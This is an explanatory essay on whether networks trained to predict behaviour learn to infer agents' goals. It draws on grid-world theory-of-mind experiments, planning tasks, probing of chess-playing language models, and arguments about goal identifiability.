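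Convention explains even more of what people write. A letter that begins "Dear Sir" ends "Yours faithfully" whatever the writer wants. People also copy each other. Ying and colleagues note that most research on how people learn from others has looked at heuristics such as copying the majority or the most successful person, and that people do seem to use them.

These objections limit how much goals can add to prediction, but knowing people's goals still helps. Goals matter most when people have a real choice or when circumstances change, and only a small share of the words in a text may depend on such situations. Habits usually serve some goal, so knowing the goal helps to predict when the habit will end. For example, the commuter may drive to the old office once or twice out of habit, but she won't do it for a year.

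Systematic errors are a bigger problem for inferring goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a model that treats mistakes as random will infer the wrong goal when someone keeps making the same mistake. Say a woman wants to go to the gym but stays at home ten evenings in a row. If we assume that she does what she wants 90 per cent of the time, independently each evening, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1 that she wants to stay at home. It is still sensible to predict that she will probably stay at home on the eleventh evening, even though the explanation is wrong.

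### The same behaviour from different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in each situation. Any pair for which

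$$p(R) = \pi$$

is a possible explanation. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless.

The agent in the corridor may want to reach the right-hand door and usually choose well, or it may want to avoid the door and usually choose badly. The second explanation reverses the signs of both $\beta$ and $Q$ in the inverse-planning formula. Since $(-\beta)(-Q) = \beta Q$, every probability stays the same. Observing the agent at the wall doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same step there too.

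Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because reversing two signs takes very little code. The measure therefore gives little reason to reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated.

Some degenerate explanations may be even simpler. The person might want nothing and follow $\pi$ anyway, or might get a reward only for doing what $\pi$ prescribes. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, and these contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. This assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

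A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation has to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and their answers to questions about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

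In a related argument on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to work out roughly what the person wants, and he considers it far from solved. A more accurate model of the person's behaviour wouldn't help, because the table is already perfectly accurate. We would need a way to separate good decisions from mistakes, and he doubts that describing human mistakes is any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

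He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. The mazes used by Baker and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues are also narrow tasks, so success in them is no evidence that the same approach could be used to work out what someone wants from a career or a marriage.

### What prediction rewards

If two explanations of a person lead to the same probabilities everywhere, they have the same loss, so training can't favour the one that correctly separates her goals from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, meaning how she would act in every situation. The observer can predict every action, so it learns nothing from seeing more of them.

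Ordinary explanations rarely make all the same predictions. The woman who stays at home may want to exercise but feel too tired, or she may dislike exercise and only claim to want it. Both explanations predict that she will stay in tonight, but they differ on what she'll do if a friend offers her a lift to the gym, or what she'll write in her diary. A large body of text covers many such occasions, and a predictor that distinguishes the two possibilities will do better on some of them. The only explanations that remain indistinguishable are those that agree on everything she could do or say, including the one with reversed signs.

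The result is also compatible with a good predictor having something like goals. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by predicting outcomes and choosing between them, since such a program is much shorter than a list of responses to every situation. The explanation in which the person "wants nothing" would then contain the same calculation as part of her planner. A network could thus have internal variables that work like goals and carry over to new situations, but we couldn't tell from its predictive accuracy alone which of them correspond to what the person really wants.

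### Shared assumptions and stated aims

People face the same ambiguity when they judge each other, yet they often agree on what someone wanted and where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody can learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. Some of the assumptions seem to develop very early. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which infants of 6 to 12 months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. Infants who knew any two of three things (the surroundings, the action and the goal) could infer the third.

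Text gives a predictor much more to learn from than movements do, because it is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they failed, such as "he took the wrong coat by mistake" or "she pretended not to see him". To predict the word "mistake", a model has to separate goals from errors as people do. It only needs to learn how people usually make this distinction, whether or not they are right.

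What people say about their aims also helps predict their actions, even though they sometimes lie and often overlook their own biases. Because of these flaws, Armstrong and Mindermann don't accept a person's own account as a way to settle what she really wants. Suppose the agent in the corridor announces which door it is heading for, and the announcement is true 95 per cent of the time. The announcement reduces the uncertainty about its goal from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, whereas watching one step reduces it only to 0.47. The upper bound on the average total prediction loss over ten steps falls from 5.69 bits to 4.98. The announcement also helps predict the first step, when there are no past steps to count.

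None of this shows which assumptions a language model learns. Researchers can test its assumptions about how rational people are by comparing its forecasts with real choices. In each of the inverse-planning models, the researchers wrote the planner and the list of possible goals by hand, but a network trained on prediction would have to learn both from examples of what agents do.

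## Networks trained to predict goal-seeking agents

A network can learn to infer goals from examples, without a hand-written planner. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) showed this with ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the behaviour of artificial agents by observing them in small grid worlds. The agents had different goals, which the researchers never told the network.

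Each world had 11 by 11 squares, a few walls and four coloured objects in random places. At every step an agent moved to a neighbouring square or stayed put, and taking an object ended the episode. The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed odds of making each move. Planners always took the best route to a favourite object. A third group were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit a marked square and then take their favourite object. Some of these networks could see only nearby squares, and some could see nothing.

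ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses earlier episodes of one agent into a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's character. The second summarises the current episode so far. The third combines both summaries with the current state of the grid and predicts what the agent will do.

### What the network had to predict

ToMnet was trained to predict the agent's next action, which is the closest equivalent to a next token. It was also trained to predict which object the agent would finally take, and how much time the agent would spend on each square from then on, with later steps counting for less. These two additional targets weaken the parallel with language models. Predicting which object an agent will take is almost the same as predicting its goal, and the training data included the correct answer. Text also contains outcomes, but a language model only has to predict an outcome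 when the text reaches it, and by then earlier sentences may have revealed it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character summary to two numbers and plotted it for 100 planners. The planners grouped by favourite object, even when the network predicted only the next action.

The test grids were new and the favourite object could be in any direction, so a program that counted an agent's past moves, like the one in the corridor, would have done badly. In a further experiment, the researchers made the penalty for each move fifty times as large for one planner in five, so these agents mostly took whatever was nearest. After seeing an agent go a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the orange object from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had instead taken a green object that was nearest, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object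 again.

The agents trained by reinforcement learning were harder to summarise. Each summary needed eight numbers instead of two, and the researchers could see no structure in these until they penalised the amount of information in each summary. Two of the numbers then tracked the kind of agent, and two others tracked its favourite object. The unpenalised summaries may have held the same information in a form that was hard to see, but the researchers report no probes that would settle this.

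They did test how much the summaries helped. The table gives the prediction loss on new agents from this group, where lower is better.

| Summaries available to ToMnet | Next action | Object taken | Future squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Current episode only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with character summaries shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

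If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the two summaries together reduce the loss by 0.39 nats, or about 0.56 bits, per action. Some of this reduction comes from knowing what kind of agent it is, since a blind agent walks until it hits a wall whatever its goal. Shuffling the character summaries made the action predictions worse than assigning all five actions equal probability (a loss of 1.61), so the network does use the character summary. The large effect on predicting the object suggests that it uses the part about preferences, though the shuffle replaced the whole summary.

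### Objects that move out of sight

Someone who hasn't seen an object move will look for it in its old place. Psychologists use this in the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child expects people to act on false beliefs. (Researchers have since given language models written stories of the same kind.)

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the false-belief test for ToMnet. When an agent reached the marked square, there was a 10 per cent chance that the four objects would swap places. The agents saw only the five-by-five area around them, so they noticed a swap only if it happened within two squares. ToMnet saw the whole grid. The researchers trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones, after showing it four earlier episodes of each new agent.

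In the main scenario, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away from it to the marked square, and then had to go back. If a swap moved the object within the agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back, but a swap it couldn't see didn't change its next move. ToMnet predicted this pattern, although it also predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents a little. A ToMnet trained without swaps predicted much the same pattern in ordinary test grids.

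This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that ToMnet tracks beliefs. In these grids, an object is out of sight exactly when it is more than two squares away. A network could make the right predictions by ignoring distant changes, without representing what the agent believes. ToMnet also adjusted its predictions to agents with wider or narrower views, but it could have done this by learning a different distance for each. A more convincing test would include nearby changes that the agent can't see and distant ones that it can. This version of ToMnet was also trained on all three prediction targets, so we don't know whether predicting actions alone would have been enough.

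Rabinowitz and colleagues had the agents report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports so that it would output explicit beliefs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places. Their network has one output for what a pedestrian wants and another for which places the pedestrian believes are open. Changing either output by hand shifts the predicted destination. But they trained both outputs on the true answers from the simulator, and they don't claim that a network could identify wants and beliefs without these labels. They point out that, without the labels, nobody can distinguish a network that infers a belief from one that has learned some behaviour correlated with that belief.

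### Subgoals in the activations

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) came closer to the conditions of language modelling in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a transformer to predict, step by step, the actions of agents whose goals never appeared in the data. Each agent visited coloured squares on a seven-by-seven grid in a set order. There were four subgoals, each requiring the agent to visit two colours in order, and each of the 16 training tasks was a sequence of three subgoals. The network received the grid and the agent's position, but not the task.

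The training loss was

$$L = -\sum_t \big[\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) + \lambda \ln p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much predicting the next observation counts. The second term helped. When $\lambda$ was very low, some networks failed to learn the subgoals at all, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is a quirk of their grid world. It does little harm to the comparison with language models, which also have to predict descriptions of what people see around them.

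Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle of the network onwards. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time if the subgoals were equally common. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's path gave more evidence of it. The low score in the early layers shows that the subgoal could not simply be read from the input.

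Still, 50 per cent is modest, because an ideal observer should be right well over half the time. It would know the subgoal for certain once an agent had reached the first colour of a pair. Either the network represents only part of what can be inferred from the information available to it, or it represents the rest in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

To see whether the subgoals could control behaviour, the researchers added a matrix $U_g$ for each subgoal $g$, which changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

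$$e \leftarrow e + U_g\, e.$$

They trained the matrices on labelled behaviour without changing the network's own weights, then switched the matrices on in order for a new task of six subgoals. None of the task's transitions from one subgoal to the next had occurred in the training tasks, yet the network completed the new task with a high success rate. The matrices worked best in the middle of the network, while probes could read the subgoal up to the last layers. This suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves.

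The experiment is less direct than the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed what the probe read. Here the researchers trained new matrices to produce the behaviour they wanted, so the matrices may have supplied some of the skill. The experiment shows that the network can pursue a subgoal imposed from outside, but not that it uses the subgoal it has inferred.

In a second experiment, an additional network learned its own edits from unlabelled behaviour, and when to switch between them. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the real changes of subgoal, but only if the action predictor had finished training and its weights stayed fixed. When both networks trained together, they usually learned to switch only once, at the very start. The subgoals therefore seem to come from the earlier training on prediction, although the additional network had the advantage of access to each whole episode,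 including future steps, during its training.

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated this with a simulated four-legged robot and another type of network. Inserting an edit for a chosen colour partway through an episode increased how often the robot reached that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The edits work in new situations, but not reliably. All the goals tested were ones that agents pursued in the training data.

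### When predicting a planner requires planning

An ideal predictor infers a person's goal and then works out what someone with that goal will do next. The second step can be difficult even if the goal is written in the prompt. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task designed to isolate that step.

In the task, several paths lead out from a central starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives all the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. An easy method is to trace the links backwards from the goal to the start and then write them in reverse order.

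During training, however, the network is always given the correct path up to the point it has to predict. After the first step, it can find each new point by looking up the only link that leads onwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The shortcut predicts all the later points perfectly, so the network can no longer learn anything from them about finding the path. Only the first step requires looking ahead. With two paths, a network that uses the shortcut has a loss of 1 bit on that step and almost zero on the rest.

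Both a transformer and a Mamba network failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that during training the network first learns to write the start and the goal, then learns the points between them through the shortcut. Accuracy on the first step rises on the training graphs because the network is memorising them, but it stays at chance on new graphs.

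This objection differs from the more common one that language models' errors accumulate as they write. With a 1 per cent chance of error per token, a 200-token text has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But a model could make such errors even if it had learned to predict each token well, whereas in the path task the network never learns to predict the crucial token. An ideal next-token predictor would find the path and avoid the extra bit of loss, so the failure comes from training rather than from the loss function.

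### Reasoning backwards from the goal

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the experiment with two paths of five points each. A network trained only to predict the next token found the right path 50 per cent of the time, however much data it was trained on. A network also trained to predict the token after that reached 100 per cent with half a million examples. It made the extra prediction only during training, and in the tests it wrote one token at a time as usual.

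Huang and colleagues examined a two-layer transformer to find out why. Suppose the links are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0. The first layer attends to the goal. The second layer finds the link that ends in 0 and copies the point at its other end, 6. The network then writes 3, 6, 0, having worked backwards from the goal as in the easy method.

For a simplified transformer, they prove that training leads to this solution. The token two places after the starting point is the goal, which is already in the prompt, so the extra prediction teaches the first layer to attend to the goal without any help from the second. The second layer then only has to learn to match a link. With next-token training alone, neither layer gets a clear signal, because attending to the goal is useful only if the second layer can already use it, and the second layer can't learn to use it until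 the first attends to it.

The proof covers only three-point paths, in a model with an extra output taken directly from the first layer. On longer paths, the token two places after the start isn't the goal, so the explanation fits less well. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on five-point paths.

Next-token training began to work once the shortcut was removed, on trees where the path forks at every point before the goal. It improved with more data and larger networks, though predicting several tokens was still better in most settings. The gap between the two methods depended heavily on the task. In Countdown, where the network must combine given numbers to reach a target, next-token training scored 60.3 per cent, compared with 64.9 for predicting seven tokens ahead. In 3-SAT, where it must find true-or-false values that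 satisfy a logical formula, the scores were 10.4 and 87.5 per cent.

### From small graphs to varied text

The path experiments refute one version of the argument from prediction, which is that a network must learn to plan because planning would lower its loss. They also suggest that a language model might fail to learn an author's plan. For example, a crime novelist who has already chosen the culprit might mention a muddy boot in chapter one. A model can predict nearly every later word well from the text before it without learning why the boot was there. Bachmann and Nagarajan have a similar worry about story-writing, but this argument rests on an analogy with the path experiments, not on an experimental result.

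Next-token training may still be able to teach a network to plan. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues gave transformers a list of a maze's connections in random order, a start and a target, and trained them to write the route. Two of these networks solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. When the researchers switched on the activation pattern for a connection that wasn't in the maze, the network could change its route to use that connection. Switching off the patterns for existing connections worked less well. The networks had to find a route, but they didn't have to infer a goal because the prompt included the target.

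Earlier evidence about such networks was weaker. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Spies and colleagues used linear probes to decode a maze's walls from the activations at a single position, but they report that previous attempts to change a network's behaviour through probes had little success.

Mazes are probably easier to learn than the star-shaped graphs for several reasons. Routes can fork at many points, as in the trees of Huang and colleagues, so the shortcut can't predict every step after the first. Some routes are short, and may teach a network skills it needs for longer ones. Each square also keeps the same name and position in every maze, which makes moving towards the target a useful first guess. The streets of Manhattan never changed at all, which helped the taxi network even more.

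Some features of human text make plans easier to predict. People often announce what they want before they act, and they describe the same events in different orders. A detective's summing-up, for example, starts with the crime and works back to the first step. Everyday plans, such as making tea, are familiar enough to predict without working backwards from the goal. The failure on path-finding is therefore most likely to matter for unusual plans, where the first step makes sense only to someone who knows the last and nobody in the text explains it.

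Developers also train large models differently from the networks in these experiments. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, learned to predict several tokens at once, and most current assistants have also had reinforcement learning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated a grid. After the model had written out its reasoning, a probe could read its next move from its activations 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The probe also did better than chance on short sequences of moves. But it was reading the model's own moves, and the model's training went well beyond prediction, so the result doesn't show whether predicting text teaches a model to work out anyone else's plan.

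## Chess games between people: the position and the player's skill

The agents in the experiments above were artificial, and researchers chose their goals. Chess lets researchers use millions of games between people who were trying to win, recorded in a text notation that can be used to train a language model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. One has 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million weights.

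The networks read each game one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. "Nf3" gives a knight's destination but not the square it came from, so a network has to work out from the earlier moves whether a knight can get there. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish. It wasn't repeating memorised games, because in a sample of 100, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

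### Reading and editing the board

Karvonen trained linear probes to identify the contents of each square, which could be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player (13 possibilities in all). Karvonen also trained a probe to distinguish strong players from weak ones. The table shows each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Network | Contents of a square | Player's skill |
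|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, which helps explain why the probe does fairly well even on an untrained network. It still does about 25 points better on the trained one, which is a large gap. In Othello, the network trained on human games had represented the board poorly. Karvonen suspected a shortage of data and used more than a hundred times as many games for chess. With enough games between people, a network can evidently learn to represent the board.

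To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The network then produced five moves in each of 5,000 positions. With the edit, 92.0 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

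The edit did make the network treat the deleted piece's square as empty. The higher score alone does not show this, because the unedited network scored so low by usually moving the deleted piece, and an edit that merely discouraged those moves would also have raised the score a good deal. But only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the altered one, such as a queen moving to the square where a pawn had been. The unedited network made almost no such moves. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pieces.

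Balogh and Jelasity (2026) are more sceptical in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks and had each play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 could make illegal moves. One network, trained on next-token prediction with Karvonen's 16 million games, made an illegal move in 10.7 per cent of games when White played random legal moves, and in 28.7 per cent when White played the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability.

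Training on random data gave better results for Othello and taxi routes, but not always for chess. Two chess networks were trained on 500,000 games each. An opponent playing random moves provoked an illegal move from the network trained on random games 95 per cent of the time, and from the network trained on high-quality games 82 per cent of the time. When White played the moves the network itself favoured, the network trained on random games did better.

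Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards their probes read play no causal role in most of the networks. However, their probes read the last layer, where little computation remains that could use the board. Karvonen's results for single layers of the smaller network fit this explanation. With no edit, 41.0 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing a middle layer raised this to 85.5 per cent, but editing the last layer raised it only to 42.5 per cent.

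### Inferring how well someone plays

Chess players have ratings, most famously on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected result. A player whose rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 500 gives 0.95. (Lichess uses a newer system called Glicko-2, but its numbers work in much the same way.)

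The training text contained no ratings. An ideal predictor would infer a player's skill from the earlier moves and average its predictions over the possible skill levels, as it would with goals. Suppose weak players blunder on 10 per cent of their moves and strong players on 2 per cent. One blunder then makes the odds that the player is weak five times as high, and about twenty moves without a blunder cancel this out.

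Karvonen therefore probed for skill between turns 25 and 35. The probe's estimates of White's rating were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe of an untrained network. The difference is modest, but most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess could not be far wrong. The skill results in the table come from an easier task, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

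Karvonen next computed a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should lead to weaker ones. The edited networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, some from the normal starting position and some from positions reached after 20 random moves.

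| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

According to Karvonen, the gain on random boards was large because the network had treated the random moves as bad play and predicted more bad moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low skill. The network had less room to improve from the normal start. The average rating in the training games was 1,690, above the network's own strength, so it was probably already playing about as well as it could.

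Subtracting the skill direction is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage makes a chess player worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98 per cent of moves stayed legal. Adding it raised the larger network's win rate to 2.6 times its former level, which damage can't explain. The direction came from ordinary games but also worked on boards that ordinary games hardly ever reach. This is evidence that the network contains information about skill, can use it, and can apply it at least to these unusual boards.

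### The same goal in every game

The network responded to the 20 random moves as if a weak player had made them, though no player had. It may be tracking something closer to the quality of the moves in the game so far than to a property of a person. The two are nearly equivalent for prediction, because a player's skill hardly changes during a game.

The experiment can't test goal inference, because both players want to win in practically every game. A network can build that goal into its general predictions about which moves people make in which positions. No probe could find a variable that separates players who want to win from players who don't, because the data contain almost none who don't. A proper test would need games in which the aim varies and the text doesn't mention it, such as games where some players need only a draw to win a tournament or are secretly trying to lose. A network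 that inferred the aim from the early moves should predict different later moves from the same position when the aims differ.

Players do have narrower aims that change, such as attacking the king or exchanging queens. Karvonen didn't probe for these, but work on predicting human moves offers an indirect clue.

### Predicting the move a person will make

The best-known programs for predicting people's chess moves are called Maia. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), the original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on players at a different rating level between 1100 and 1900. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, excluding opening moves and positions where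 a player was short of time.

| System | Human move predicted | Weights | Input includes earlier play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million | No |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, predicted human moves better than two systems built to do so. But unlike them, it had access to the earlier moves.

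Maia-3 predicted moves substantially more accurately when Monroe and colleagues added the previous seven positions to its input, which already included the current position and the players' ratings. Going back 31 positions gave no significant further gain. The rules of chess make the past almost irrelevant once the current position is known, but Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses, so past moves help to predict the next one. This is the closest thing in chess to evidence that a player's changing aims are worth inferring. It isn't decisive, because recent moves may also show which part of the board a player is looking at.

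*Otter* (2026) reports a larger increase, from 47.61 to 55.23 per cent, after adding the move history and the clock. Its position-only version scored well below the 53.25 per cent that Maia-2's developers report for it, so the increase probably overstates how much the additions help.

Players also have lasting habits. *Matilda* (2026) describes work in which further training on a single player's games raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, although this took at least 5,000 games. Other networks could recognise players from their games.

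A shortage of time also influences players' moves. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a network with about 23 million weights, only one of which received the players' remaining time and recent pace. That version predicted 56.19 per cent of moves, compared with 55.46 per cent for the other. When players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, the advantage grew to about 2.4 percentage points.

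The average gain from including the clock is tiny, given how much time pressure affects people. By a chess engine's evaluation, people's moves in time trouble lost more than twice as much as moves made at leisure. Checking whether the network's most likely move matches the person's move misses most of this effect, so Dziwniel and Lu also counted blunders in 183,426 positions where players were short of time. In the positions with less than 5 per cent of the time left, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the version with the clock and 9.5 per cent for the version without it. When the researchers set the clock input to show plenty of time on the same boards, the clock version's rate fell to 9.0 per cent. The network therefore uses the clock to predict when people will make mistakes.

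A network can predict a player's mistake while still representing what the player missed. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) took positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder if the rating is low and the best move if it is high. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate whatever the rating.

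Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, separately for different concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It reached 80.0 per cent when the new layer was trained only on activations at the highest rating. These output layers did badly on positions involving other concepts, so the retraining had not simply made the model better at chess in general. Maia-2 can thus represent a threat on the board while predicting that a beginner will overlook it. These probes do not show whether it also represents the beginner's own view of the board.

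### Playing better than the players in the data

A network that imitates weak players can beat them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess games by players below a rating cutoff. The networks with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the one with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

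The gain depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a network chooses among its predictions. At temperature $\tau$ it selects move $x$ with probability

$$p_\tau(x) \propto p(x)^{1/\tau},$$

so a low temperature favours the moves it already considers most likely. Suppose five players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time, and each has a favourite mistake that the others never make. The network learns the average, which is 0.4 for the best move and 0.12 for each mistake. At a temperature of 1 it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 69 per cent, and near zero it plays the best move every time. The effect is that of a majority vote.

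Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position, a network at temperature 1 can't do better than the best player in its data. In their experiments, most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have been costly. They suspect that the third network failed to improve because its data was less varied, and they found less varied moves in the positions common enough to measure.

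So playing better than people is not evidence that a network has inferred that they want to win. Averaging the players' moves is enough, provided that they make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also states that errors must be uncorrelated. Averaging preserves a mistake that most players share, so it doesn't separate what people want from their systematic errors.

### Looking ahead

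Good players choose a move by imagining the replies to it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out many continuations. The researchers switched off the search and studied the network, which has 109 million weights and a Lichess rating of over 2600 without search.

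Leela was trained very differently from Karvonen's networks. Its input was the board itself rather than a record of the game. It learned from games the engine had played against itself, and it was trained to match the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine rather than to predict human moves. The target for each position therefore already reflected a search through future moves.

Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers made a small change to the board that ruined the solution, then copied activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original, one square at a time.

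The square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Altering the network's activations for that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or in the change to the board, had an average effect of 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

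These puzzles favour looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position, but can extend to seven moves and cover more than one line of play.

Leela could learn this partly because its training did not allow the shortcut that made the path-finding networks fail. It never received the first steps of a winning line as a hint for the rest, so it had to choose the first move from the position alone. A network trained on human games also has to predict first moves, but many of those follow from habit or a familiar pattern. Leela also represents the best line, whereas predicting a particular person's moves would require representing the line that person has in mind, including any mistakes in it.

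Even in Leela, the result of looking ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where the right move was the network's first choice in some middle layer but not in its output. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. It still showed signs of looking ahead, and the part of Leela that predicts who will win rated the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

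## Inferring the author behind a document

Writers' aims vary much more than those of chess players, nearly all of whom want to win. One product reviewer wants to warn other buyers, another wants to vent frustration, and a third was paid by the seller. Few state their aim. A predictor that could infer it from the opening sentences should predict the rest of the review better.

### Meaning from text alone

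Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what speakers mean to achieve. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) They describe meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that someone can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. A corpus contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller hold that no quantity of them carries enough information to reconstruct the pairs.

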